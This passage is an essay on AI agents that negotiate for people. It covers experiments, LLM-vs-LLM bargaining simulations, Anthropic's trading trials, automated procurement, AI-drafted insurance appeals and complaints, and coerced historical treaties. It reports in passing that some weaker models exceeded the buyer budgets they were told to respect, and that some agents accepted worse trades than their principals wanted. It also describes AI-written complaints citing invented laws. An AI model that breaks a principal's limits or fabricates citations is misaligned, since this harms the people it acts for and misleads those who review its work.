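So far delegation looks bad for fairness, but some experiments suggest the opposite. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) found that people acted more fairly when they instructed an agent in advance than when they dealt with others directly. Köbis and colleagues (2025, *Nature*), however, found that people became more dishonest when they delegated to AI through an interface that let them set a goal.

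Part of the explanation may be when people decide. A responder with an offer in front of her can see exactly how much money she would lose by refusing. Someone who writes instructions beforehand has to decide how her agent should treat a whole range of offers, which makes it easier to think about what would be reasonable. The meta-analysis of ultimatum games supports this without involving any machines. In some of those experiments, responders had to state the least they would accept before seeing an offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that offers were higher in these experiments and responders were less willing to accept a given offer. (Nicholas and Rai used this method too, so their 35 stubborn responders might have been more flexible with real money in front of them.)

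Delegation may therefore help the weaker side. If the villagers decide in advance that they won't accept less than 20, their delegate won't give in when offered 11. Programming delegates to refuse unfair offers is one of the remedies discussed later.

The form of the instructions also matters. A factory owner who writes the rule "offer the village 11 and hide the health report" has to spell out what he is doing. If he instead sets the goal "maximise profit", the agent may do the same thing without his having to say so. Setting a goal lets him avoid responsibility, much as hiring a selfish human agent would. Loyal delegates will probably get many such goals, because people use agents to avoid writing detailed rules.

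People's behaviour also depends on whether they are aware of the person who gets hurt. In the Osaka experiment, refusals fell when a person might lose money, even though participants never met that person. An owner who gives his agent a general goal may never think about a particular household. These differences could explain why De Melo's participants became fairer while Hamman's recipients ended up with almost nothing, but this explanation is untested. The experiments used different tasks. Köbis and colleagues also measured dishonesty rather than unfairness, and a person can make a very unfair offer without lying.

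### Advisers, coaches and delegates

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most favourable to the optimists. In it, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns.

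Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model suggested a move as an adviser, commented on the player's own plan as a coach, and made the move for the player as a delegate. Players could use or ignore the help on each turn.

Groups with access to delegates achieved about 62% of the largest possible gain. Groups with coaches achieved 56% and groups with advisers 54%, about the same as people without AI in an earlier study. The improvement with delegates could be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10). Because the 72 people without AI came from the earlier study, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to play with or without AI.

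People in the earlier study had traded cautiously and preferred swaps that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip. The delegates proposed larger and less even trades, which often left both sides better off because the players valued the colours differently. The fairness norm had limited mutual gains in these games, and ignoring it did not hurt the other side. Players who made all their own offers gained 22% of the maximum on average, compared with 20% for those who let the delegate make at least one offer and 18% for people in the earlier study. The difference between 22% and 18% was not statistically significant after correction either.

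This supports Krier's view that people miss good deals because finding them is hard. It is much weaker evidence about power, because everyone had access to the same model, the researchers assigned the chip values at random, and no player was in the factory's position. The main results are group totals and individual averages, which don't show how evenly the players shared the gains.

When Zhu and colleagues asked participants which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% chose the adviser and only 19% the delegate, and many said they wanted to stay in control. In the delegate games, players used the AI for about half of their offers but only about a quarter of their responses, perhaps because they found it easier to judge an offer than to invent one. Most kept for themselves the power to reject offers, which is what disciplines the other side in the ultimatum game. They could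 do this because the game had only nine turns, but nobody could personally approve the thousands of small deals that Krier imagines.

The delegates in this experiment were also all equally good. Anthropic's later market trial tested whether people notice when their own delegate is worse than the other side's.

### Larger sums and desperate people

In half of the ultimatum games in the meta-analysis, players divided about $10 or less, so punishing a stranger might mean giving up only $2. But larger sums don't change proposers' behaviour much. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that going from the smallest sum to the largest, which was 17.6% of a country's yearly income per person (about two months' income), lowers the share offered by less than 6 percentage points. Responders do reject fewer offers when more money is at stake, so the threat of refusal weakens as the sums grow.

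Even in the larger games, the experimenters gave people money they had not been counting on, so a responder who refused went home no poorer than she came. The hiker in the desert was too desperate to refuse, as is a family that needs money for medicine this month. The experiments provide little evidence about such people, and the objection about power is mainly about them.

Proposers also offer less as they gain experience with the game. A factory's delegate could have far more experience than any student in an experiment, and could learn which households tend to refuse and which accept almost anything. It could then make high offers only to those that tend to refuse. In the laboratory, the proposer can't tell timid responders from angry ones, and this protects the timid ones, much as a single price protected buyers with urgent needs.

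A laboratory responder can also block the whole deal by refusing, but a single household can't when the factory needs only a majority to sign. A household that refused in anger would probably be left with the smoke and no money.

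## Simulated negotiations between unequal AI models

In the chip-trading experiment, every player had help from the same AI model. In a real market, a large retailer may use the best model available while its customer uses a free one. Researchers have simulated this mismatch by having language models bargain with each other thousands of times, with no people involved.

### What a weak model costs its user

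Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and homes. (This is not the Zhu who led the chip-trading experiment.) Five of the models came from OpenAI: o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5. The others were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. Every model bought from and sold to each of the nine, including itself. Each pairing covered 50 products at five different buyer budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost.

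More capable models generally got better prices in both roles. To estimate the cost of having a weak one, Zhu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 cases in which every pairing they examined had reached a deal. Some of the results were:

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount off retail | Payment compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
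| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |

Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers. The 14.1% figure, which the paper describes as lost profit, is a fall in the price, so profit fell by a larger percentage. If an item costs the seller 80 and would have sold for 100, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from 20 to 6.

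These percentages are rough. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive homes dominate the results, and the wholesale costs are GPT-4o's estimates. Looking only at cases where everyone reached a deal also leaves out the sales that a tough negotiator lost. Overall, o3 got the best prices but closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 earned the most total profit. A village that badly needs an agreement might do better with GPT-4.1's style than o3's.

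Some models also broke their instructions by exceeding the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, while none of the newer OpenAI and DeepSeek models did so in more than 3%. Krier's argument depends on delegates refusing bad deals, which the weakest models did not always do. However, a simple check on the final price would catch most of these mistakes.

Richer buyers did not always get better deals. Buyers' agents with large budgets bargained less hard, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points lower at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. But part of the gap in discounts is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount.

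### A case where the weaker model earned more

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) report a result that seems to contradict all this. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a retailer's agent and a supplier's agent had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the retailer's agent knew whether demand would be high or low. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

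In one test, GPT-4o-mini had an expected profit of $2,782 as the buyer, while the much more capable GPT-5.2 had $2,059. GPT-4o-mini's figure accounts for the negotiations in which it failed to reach a deal or agreed to a contract that lost money. Liang and Xu conclude that "capability promotes balanced outcomes rather than partisan ones".

But GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 never bargained with each other. Each bought from a copy of itself, so GPT-4o-mini had the advantage of a weak seller. In the deals that made sense for both sides, GPT-4o-mini earned $1,699 as the seller, while GPT-5.2 earned $2,823 in the same role.

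The result also depends on the retail price, which was $120 in this test. At the $60 price used in the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini's buyers got 39.8% of the surplus and GPT-5.2's got 37.9%. The difference nearly disappeared, and the stronger model's deals were slightly further from an equal split. The results for Alibaba's models contradict the conclusion more clearly. When these models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share rose from 53% with the weakest model to 91% with the strongest.

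Liang and Xu did test a mismatch directly, by pairing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. Each row below is an average over 240 negotiations at the lower retail price:

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $655 | $777 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $562 | $931 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $824 | $680 | $1,504 |
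| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $607 | $926 | $1,534 |

If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and the seller upgrades to GPT-5.2, the total value rises by $61 because the better model also finds better quantities, but the buyer loses $93. If the buyer upgrades instead, the total rises by $72 and the seller loses $97. In both cases, the side that upgrades gets all of the extra value and some of the other side's money.

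Each side therefore has a reason to upgrade its delegate whether or not the other does. If both upgrade, the seller earns $149 more than at the start and the buyer earns $48 less. The buyer's loss could be chance, but there is no sign in these figures that both sides benefit when both upgrade, even though their combined earnings rise.

The two studies agree when the opponents are the same. A stronger model tends to win against a weaker one from the same company, which comparing matched pairs can't reveal. The kind of bargain also matters. When the models haggled over homes and cars, the seller lost every dollar the buyer saved, but the supplier and retailer could create more value by choosing the right quantity. GPT-5.2 was better at choosing the quantity, which is how it could reach more efficient deals and still earn less as a buyer.

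Training may also make some models more even-handed. GPT-5.2's written reasoning often referred to fair splits, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus. But these models come from different companies, and Liang and Xu doubt that a single effect of training explains such differences. Results also varied by company when the strongest models bargained with each other. Alibaba's strongest model in the study, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. So a user can't judge how well a model will bargain from its general ability alone.

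### How much the village would lose

Neither side in the supply-chain study gets anything without a deal, so each side's share of the surplus is its bargaining weight. Against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 got 65% as the seller and 52% as the buyer, or about 59% on average. When the best models from different companies were paired, the stronger model in each pair averaged between 54% and 59% across the two roles.

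If the factory's delegate had a weight of 0.59, the factory would get about 78 and the village 22, compared with 75 and 25 for equal delegates. If the village had the better delegate, it would get about 28. These gaps are smaller than the one in the earlier example, which gave the factory a weight of 0.7. A modest change in the village's position would also matter more than these gaps. If the village could count on 20 without a deal instead of 10, it would get 30 with equal delegates.

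This estimate may be too low for people with very weak models. GPT-5-mini is a fairly capable model, and the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5 is probably much wider. Zhu and colleagues also tested six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and found that larger ones got better prices in both roles, so people whose delegates have to run on cheap phones may get worse deals.

### Whether models press an advantage

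Liang and Xu varied power by making one side less patient. In some runs, the buyer kept only 40% of a deal's value after each round of delay, while the seller kept 90%. In theory, the buyer should then get about 13% of the surplus, but the AI buyers got 40%. With the roles reversed, the buyer should get about 91%, but the AI buyers got 71%. All nine models shared the surplus more equally than theory predicts.

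The AI delegates gave more of the surplus to the patient side, so they responded to power, but they didn't exploit it fully. This is the best evidence in these studies that AI delegates would soften inequality. It is unclear whether this will last, because when the seller was the impatient side, the strongest models took more of the surplus as buyers than the weakest ones did, which is closer to what the theory predicts. Part of that difference may come from Qwen3-Max, which got most of the surplus as a buyer whenever it bargained with itself.

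A principal can also make an agent act more patiently than the principal's own situation would justify. When each round of delay cost the principal 30% of the deal's value, seven of the nine models earned more on average as sellers if their instructions put the cost at only 10%, but only three did as buyers. The test made this trick unrealistically easy because the other side's agent received the false figure as a fact. A poor village could use the trick to try to hide its urgency from a factory, but a real factory's agent would have no reason to believe the figure.

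### Differences in instructions

Giving everyone the same model would not make their delegates equal, because people give them different instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, kept the model the same and varied the people who wrote its prompts. According to Liang and Xu, the differences between these people persisted in the results and even grew. Someone who can't explain clearly what she wants may therefore get worse terms than someone who can, even if both use the same model.

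A much larger competition supports the same conclusion. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues collected prompts from 286 people and ran 182,812 negotiations between AI agents. Liang and Xu report that the choice of prompt strategy was a central cause of the differences in results, and that warm language helped in open-ended talks. But in Liang and Xu's own simulation, the differences between companies mostly persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so a model's habits in making and accepting offers matter too.

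Money can buy good instructions. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) reports that special prompts and extra training substantially improved models' bargaining. If companies keep these methods to themselves, the factory will have a better delegate even when the village uses the same underlying model. If developers build them into ordinary products, the gap could shrink.

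### Barter among many agents

Krier's vision also requires agents to find deals among thousands of parties. Imas and Krishnan describe a simple experiment that tests this. Each agent starts with one good, wants a different one, and can take one action per round. It succeeds if it ends up with the good it wants.

Barter worked with very few agents, but the success rate was already below 50% with 8 to 12. One difficulty is that sometimes no two agents can make a useful swap. Suppose a baker wants fish, a fisherman wants shoes and a shoemaker wants bread. No two of them can satisfy each other, so someone has to accept a good he doesn't want and trade it on. A delegate that accepts only trades that immediately help its principal would get stuck.

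The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. Eight agents form 28 pairs, 12 form 66, and the 10,000 residents in Krier's factory example would form about 50 million.

Imas and Krishnan then tried three remedies. A central planner helped only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs also did little, and the agents never used them as money, although the models can explain why money is useful. When the researchers set up an exchange where agents could make bids and offers in money, every agent got what it wanted.

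This means that fast communication alone doesn't remove transaction costs, which doesn't refute Krier, since his agents already bargain with prices. It also means that someone has to build the market where the agents meet, and whoever builds it can choose rules that favour some participants. A perfect success rate also doesn't show how the agents divided the gains. In a real exchange, a family with no money couldn't bid.

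Negotiations that need most of the parties to agree can fail some of them in another way. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, reran a game in which six parties negotiate over a sports complex. Only one party may propose the final deal. The deal passes if at least five parties accept it, including two with vetoes, and each party automatically accepts a deal that meets its minimum score.

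When GPT-4o mini played all six parties, 8 of 10 games ended in a deal, but every deal left at least one party below its minimum. That minimum was usually what the party would have got without any agreement, so these deals were probably not Pareto improvements. Average inequality still looked low, with a Gini coefficient of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1.

Ten games are too few for precise estimates. The game may also be a poor test of negotiation, because in many versions a single model working alone did about as well as six models talking to each other. It could guess from the game's description what the others wanted. Still, households face this same danger when the factory needs only a majority.

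### Old models and missing principals

Many of the models in these studies are now old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022. GPT-4o mini and the Qwen2.5 models came out in 2024, and the strongest models in the haggling study came out in the first half of 2025. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro followed in late 2025, and GPT-5.4, which people faced in Osaka, came later.

Some of the problems are already much smaller in newer models. In the supply-chain study, 36% of GPT-4o-mini's deals lost money for one side, while GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max made no such deals when each bargained with itself. Newer models may make fewer loss-making deals without closing the gap between people who can afford the best delegate and people who can't.

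A more serious weakness is that neither of the two main studies gives one side a much better alternative to a deal than the other. Liang and Xu set both sides' outside options to zero, and the simulated shoppers can walk away from a purchase without losing anything. These studies can measure how skill and patience change the division of a surplus, but not how much a side loses because it badly needs the deal.

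The researchers also wrote down exactly what each side wanted, whereas a real delegate has to find out how much clean air or a quick payment is worth to its principal. No real person depends on the results. A simulated shopper doesn't go without medicine when talks fail, and she can't get angry about an unfair offer, or notice that she overpaid and switch to a better agent. Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded its employees' own belongings, comes closer to testing how real people respond.

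## Trials and deployments with real money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude first spent a few minutes asking each volunteer what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each volunteer got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system, and they could not consult the volunteers before closing a deal.

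Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and the same belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned which market was real only after filling in a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, so nobody paid a price that Haiku had negotiated. The agents in that market struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

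### What the better model was worth

Because chance decided who got which model, the two mixed markets give good evidence of the difference it made:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
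| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of about $2.50 is large. In the most striking case, a broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

The two price effects nearly cancel out, so the estimates imply that the price would be only 23 cents lower if both sides had Haiku than if both had Opus. A weak delegate therefore cost its principal money mainly when the other side had a strong one, much as in the simulated negotiations.

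The extra deals may also have been taken from other participants. Two more deals is a lot when the average participant took part in five or six per market, but the totals don't suggest that weaker agents reduced trading overall. The four markets produced 782 deals, with 186 in the real one and an average of about 199 in the other three.

If the agent respected the owner's minimum price, the owner still gained from selling the bike at $38. Both prices could be Pareto improvements over no sale, but with the better model, the buyer paid $27 more.

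### Whether people noticed

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. An average near 4 is weak evidence of fairness, though, because the average would also be 4 if half the deals scored 1 and half scored 7. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales would have cancelled out in the average.

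The survey's other main question avoids this problem. It asked people to rank everything their agents had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to show that the model made no difference. Even if seven in ten people preferred their Opus results, a test this small would miss it about half the time.

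Still, the participants had a better chance of noticing than real customers would, because they saw all four sets of results side by side. Yet 11 of them preferred the weaker model's results, which is worrying for Krier's argument about competition.

Some of them may have had good reasons. They were ranking items as well as prices, and getting something they liked could easily matter more than saving a few dollars. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and a lower price would not have made that a good purchase.

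People's instructions affected the results less than the model did. Some people told their agents to be friendly, while one wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was no longer significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models because people chose their own instructions. Anthropic also notes that the finding seems to conflict with the study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts did affect the results.

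The larger limitation is that the participants were volunteers who worked together. One asked his agent to be nice because it would be dealing with his coworkers. They were spending money that Anthropic had given them on things like a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. As in the simulations, anyone could refuse a deal and be no worse off, so the trial can't show what happens when one side badly needs a deal. It also can't show what happens when a company has a strong incentive to trick the other side's agent.

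### A second trial, with books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) repeated the idea across six offices, using books instead of money. Each employee brought a book to give away and told Claude what they liked to read in a chat of about five minutes. Each also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent had understood them. Given two of those books, the agent picked the one its principal had ranked higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the markets fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their principals, not because the agents traded badly.

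Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions, though the instructions had some effect. According to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better for their principals. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their principals had ranked lower, so that everyone would get a book.

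That was kind, but it was loyal only if the principals would have wanted it. Most colleagues would probably accept a slightly less interesting summer read, but a family selling its house would be less pleased with a worse deal.

### Companies that automate their bargaining

People can beat a careless AI negotiator, so customers would do very well against firms that used one. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. In an earlier trial at Anthropic, a customer offered an AI shopkeeper $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it did not accept the offer.

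Large buyers use more restricted systems. Walmart uses a chatbot from Pactum, which sells software for negotiating with suppliers, and the chatbot works within limits that the buyer sets. ProcureCon Supply Chain, an industry conference, quotes a Harvard Business Review article on the first trial, in which Walmart invited 100 small suppliers of things like shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64%, against a target of 20%, and the talks took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got an average of 35 more days to pay.

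The extra time to pay could hurt suppliers about as much as the lower price. Suppose, as in the example about patience, that a year's delay costs the strong side 5% and the weak side 15%. Waiting 35 more days for a payment then costs the supplier about 1.4% of it, while paying later saves Walmart only about 0.5%. Unless the supplier gets something in return, this term leaves the two sides worse off overall. The suppliers who signed may have got something in return, since they could have declined, and more than a third of those invited did not sign.

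These savings are often relative to no negotiation at all. In an interview with Procurement Magazine (2026), Pactum says that "the vast majority of suppliers are not being negotiated with", because buyers don't have enough staff. Saving 1.5% on a $20,000 contract is worth $300, which would hardly pay for a professional negotiator's day. Small suppliers were protected from hard bargaining because their contracts didn't justify that expense, and low-cost AI delegates remove this protection.

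*Procurement in the Age of Automation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that automated negotiation saved the shipping company Maersk 7–8% compared with manual negotiation, on $1 billion of yearly spending. It also reports that Walmart's international division gained at least 5% in value over traditional negotiation, on more than $7 billion. These gains are larger than those in the first Walmart trial, but the article covers several kinds of automated negotiation as well as chatbots.

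All these figures measure what the buyer gained, and most come from the buyers themselves or from people selling the software. Pactum's chief executive told Fortune (2021) that Walmart gained 2.8–6.8% in profitability on each supplier deal. Pactum's website says that 90% of suppliers called it the easiest negotiation they had ever had. That may well be true, but Project Deal suggests that people can find a negotiation pleasant and still get a poor deal. To know whether automation widened the gap between buyers and suppliers, someone would have to measure how suppliers' profits changed. If the buyers' gains came mostly from lower prices and later payment, it probably did, because only the stronger side in these deals had an AI negotiator.

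### Appeals against insurers

For weaker parties, the most promising use of AI so far is helping people make claims they would otherwise abandon. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, an analysis of US government data, found that insurers on the federal marketplace for individual health plans denied 20% of all claims. Few patients appeal, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025). The article profiles Counterforce Health, whose AI searches a patient's policy for the best argument and drafts the appeal letter. Counterforce is free, while a rival, Claimable, charges $50 per case, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

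Claimable and Counterforce both advertise high success rates. Claimable's pilot won 80% of its appeals, which HIT Consultant (2024) describes as 1.6 times the industry average. ShiftShapers' *AI Declares War on Denials with Neal Shah*, a podcast episode with Counterforce's founder, puts Counterforce's rate at over 70%, compared with 40–50% nationally. IntuitionLabs, itself a software vendor, warns that such figures are marketing claims and not directly comparable with official data. Claimable can automate appeals for only 28 conditions and 90 treatments, and these may be cases that patients tend to win anyway. Without data on similar patients who wrote their own letters, nobody can tell how much the AI contributed.

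The success rate may matter less than the number of people who appeal, though. Suppose insurers deny claims by 1,000 patients, 10 appeal, and 5 win. If AI raises the success rate from 50% to 75% but nobody else appeals, 7 or 8 win. If it makes appealing so easy that 100 people do it, 50 win even at the old success rate. The extra cases might be weaker, but a fairly ordinary letter could still be worth thousands of dollars to a patient who would otherwise have given up.

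### Complaints against banks

The best evidence that AI helps the weaker side comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that forwards them to the company concerned. The company then decides whether to offer relief, such as money or a corrected record. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1.1 million complaints from 2015 to March 2024. They used a detection program to find complaints that were almost certainly AI-written, which rose from almost none before ChatGPT to 9.8% of the monthly total. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates the share at 17.7% by August 2024, using a different method.

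Companies gave relief for 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of the others. People who use AI may differ in other ways, so Shin and colleagues used two facts about the complainant's neighbourhood that should affect a company's answer only through AI use: how many homes have internet access, and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, and neither predicted relief in the years before ChatGPT. By this method, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

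Three experiments with a total of 1,010 people support this. Participants said they would be more likely to pay compensation when ChatGPT had edited a complaint without changing its facts. On a 7-point scale, the difference was about 0.3 points in two experiments and 0.17 in the third, which used edited and unedited complaints of similar length. Two of the experiments recruited people who had worked in finance, but these participants weren't giving away their employer's money.

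Here the comparison is with a person writing alone. Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer" because the people who used it would have been less likely to get relief without it. That is good evidence that AI narrowed the gap between its users and better-placed complainants. They also write that the people who struggled most gained the most, but their main estimate doesn't show this because it is an average effect for everyone who used AI. And if companies are simply impressed by polished writing, people who still write their own complaints could lose out.

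Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, found that complaints from low-income and African American areas were 30% less likely to result in financial compensation. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025) partly explains why. Richer and better-educated people more often ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents. A chatbot can tell anyone to ask for a refund, but it can't supply documents they have lost.

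Haendler and Heimer also found that the gap was almost absent under the Obama administration and much larger under the first Trump administration, which they attribute partly to companies expecting a friendlier regulator. So a complaint's force depends partly on what the company fears will happen if it refuses. In the factory example, AI can help the village write a better letter, but the regulator affects the threat point.

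### When the complaints pile up

Agencies that handle complaints have started to make them harder to file. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and 88% were about credit reports (Orrick, *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025*, 2026). In June 2026 it announced reforms to restore the system's "integrity and utility" (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System*, 2026). The CFPB blames credit repair firms for using AI to mass-produce disputes so that lenders will delete legitimate debts, according to Berry's American Banker article, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*. People must now verify their identity and address, and try the standard dispute process before filing a complaint. The CFPB also wants credit bureaus to be able to identify "frivolous" complaints, including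 AI-generated ones, according to the same article.

Shin and colleagues' data end before all of this, so the 6.9-point figure may already be out of date. They also could not observe how companies' attitudes to AI-written complaints changed over time. A company that used to assume a polished letter came from a serious customer may now assume a chatbot wrote it.

Ombudsmen in other countries are less enthusiastic about complaints written with AI. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service found that up to a third of a sample of recent complaints looked AI-written, according to *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* from Which?. Some people answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. The service also says AI can help vulnerable people explain what happened to them. When asked in how many cases AI had improved a complainant's chances, the head of South Africa's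 ombudsman scheme answered "none, as far as I am aware", according to *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated Complaints Filled With False Citations*.

Her answer is only an impression, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the American results. In the US data, a company decides whether it is worth giving the customer something, and good presentation may well help. But an ombudsman has to establish who is right, so invented case law wastes time. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk* reports that the South African scheme now also receives AI-written replies from financial institutions.

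If both sides can write endlessly for free, agencies will have to limit complaints another way. British public bodies are considering word limits and fixed forms, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. The Financial Ombudsman Service expects 15% more complaints this year than it budgeted for, partly because of AI, and will add a registration stage next year, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. Word limits seem harmless, and might even help people who write badly. The American rules are more worrying. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that they discourage people from challenging mistakes in their credit reports. A credit repair firm can learn the new procedure once and use it for thousands of clients, while someone with a single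 wrong entry has to work it out alone, whether or not they ever used AI.

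## Treaties and settlements signed under pressure

A government facing a stronger state often has no higher authority to appeal to, and for most of history the stronger state could also go to war if talks failed. Both sides signed the treaties made under such threats, but the weaker side usually did so because it expected war to be worse. These treaties are a hard test for the view that consent and mutual gain make an agreement acceptable.

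### The price of Haiti's recognition

By 1804, people the French had enslaved in the colony of Saint-Domingue had driven out the French army and founded Haiti. France still claimed the colony, and no other country recognised the new state. *A Debt of Dishonor* (Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues, 2022) traces how France came to sell Haiti its recognition.

Haitian leaders seem to have raised the idea of a payment themselves. In 1824 President Jean-Pierre Boyer sent envoys to offer 100 million francs, according to one account, though another says Haiti never offered more than 80 million. France refused. In April 1825 King Charles X issued a decree granting independence on condition that Haiti pay 150 million francs in five yearly instalments and favour French trade. The money would compensate former plantation owners for their losses, including the people they had enslaved. In July, 14 warships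 with 528 cannons arrived at Port-au-Prince. The king's envoy had orders to impose the terms by force if necessary, according to FOKAL's *Haiti the double debt of independence*. Boyer agreed within five days.

The treaty was probably better for Haiti than a blockade or an invasion, and Prussia, the Netherlands and Britain recognised the country soon afterwards. But Haiti had already been independent for 21 years, and compared with that position it paid an enormous sum for very little. The London Times wrote in 1828 that "the Republic was as independent before the treaty as it has been since."

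The sum was at least ten times the Haitian state's annual revenue, according to BnF's *Haiti's independence debt*, and one estimate that Oosterlinck and colleagues cite implies 58 times. To pay the first instalment, Haiti borrowed 30 million francs in Paris at 6% interest but received only 24 million after the banks took their share. If the 58-times estimate is right, the interest alone would have taken about 70% of the state's annual revenue. Haiti defaulted on the second instalment.

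In 1838 France formally recognised Haiti as a sovereign state and cut the remaining 120 million to 60 million. This brought the total indemnity down to 90 million, about what Boyer had reportedly offered before the fleet arrived. Haiti eventually paid, with several interruptions, and a French spokesman said in 2004 that the case had been closed since 1885. France had used warships to get Haiti to sign for 150 million, but Haiti couldn't afford to pay that much. Boyer's earlier offer was also made under some pressure, since Haiti would have had little reason to offer anything if France had given up its claim.

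### China and Japan

In August 1842, during the First Opium War, British forces reached Nanjing and were ready to attack it. Chinese officials signed the Treaty of Nanking on a British warship, HMS Cornwallis. They agreed to open five ports, give up Hong Kong Island and pay 21 million silver dollars. According to Chiculture's *The Treaty of Nanking and its Aftermath*, 6 million of this was for opium that China had confiscated, 3 million for unpaid debts and 12 million for the cost of the war.

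The factory would lose 2 by carrying out its dirty-fuel threat, whereas Britain made China pay for the expedition that had forced China to sign. A state that can recover the cost of its threats in the settlement has much less reason to hold back.

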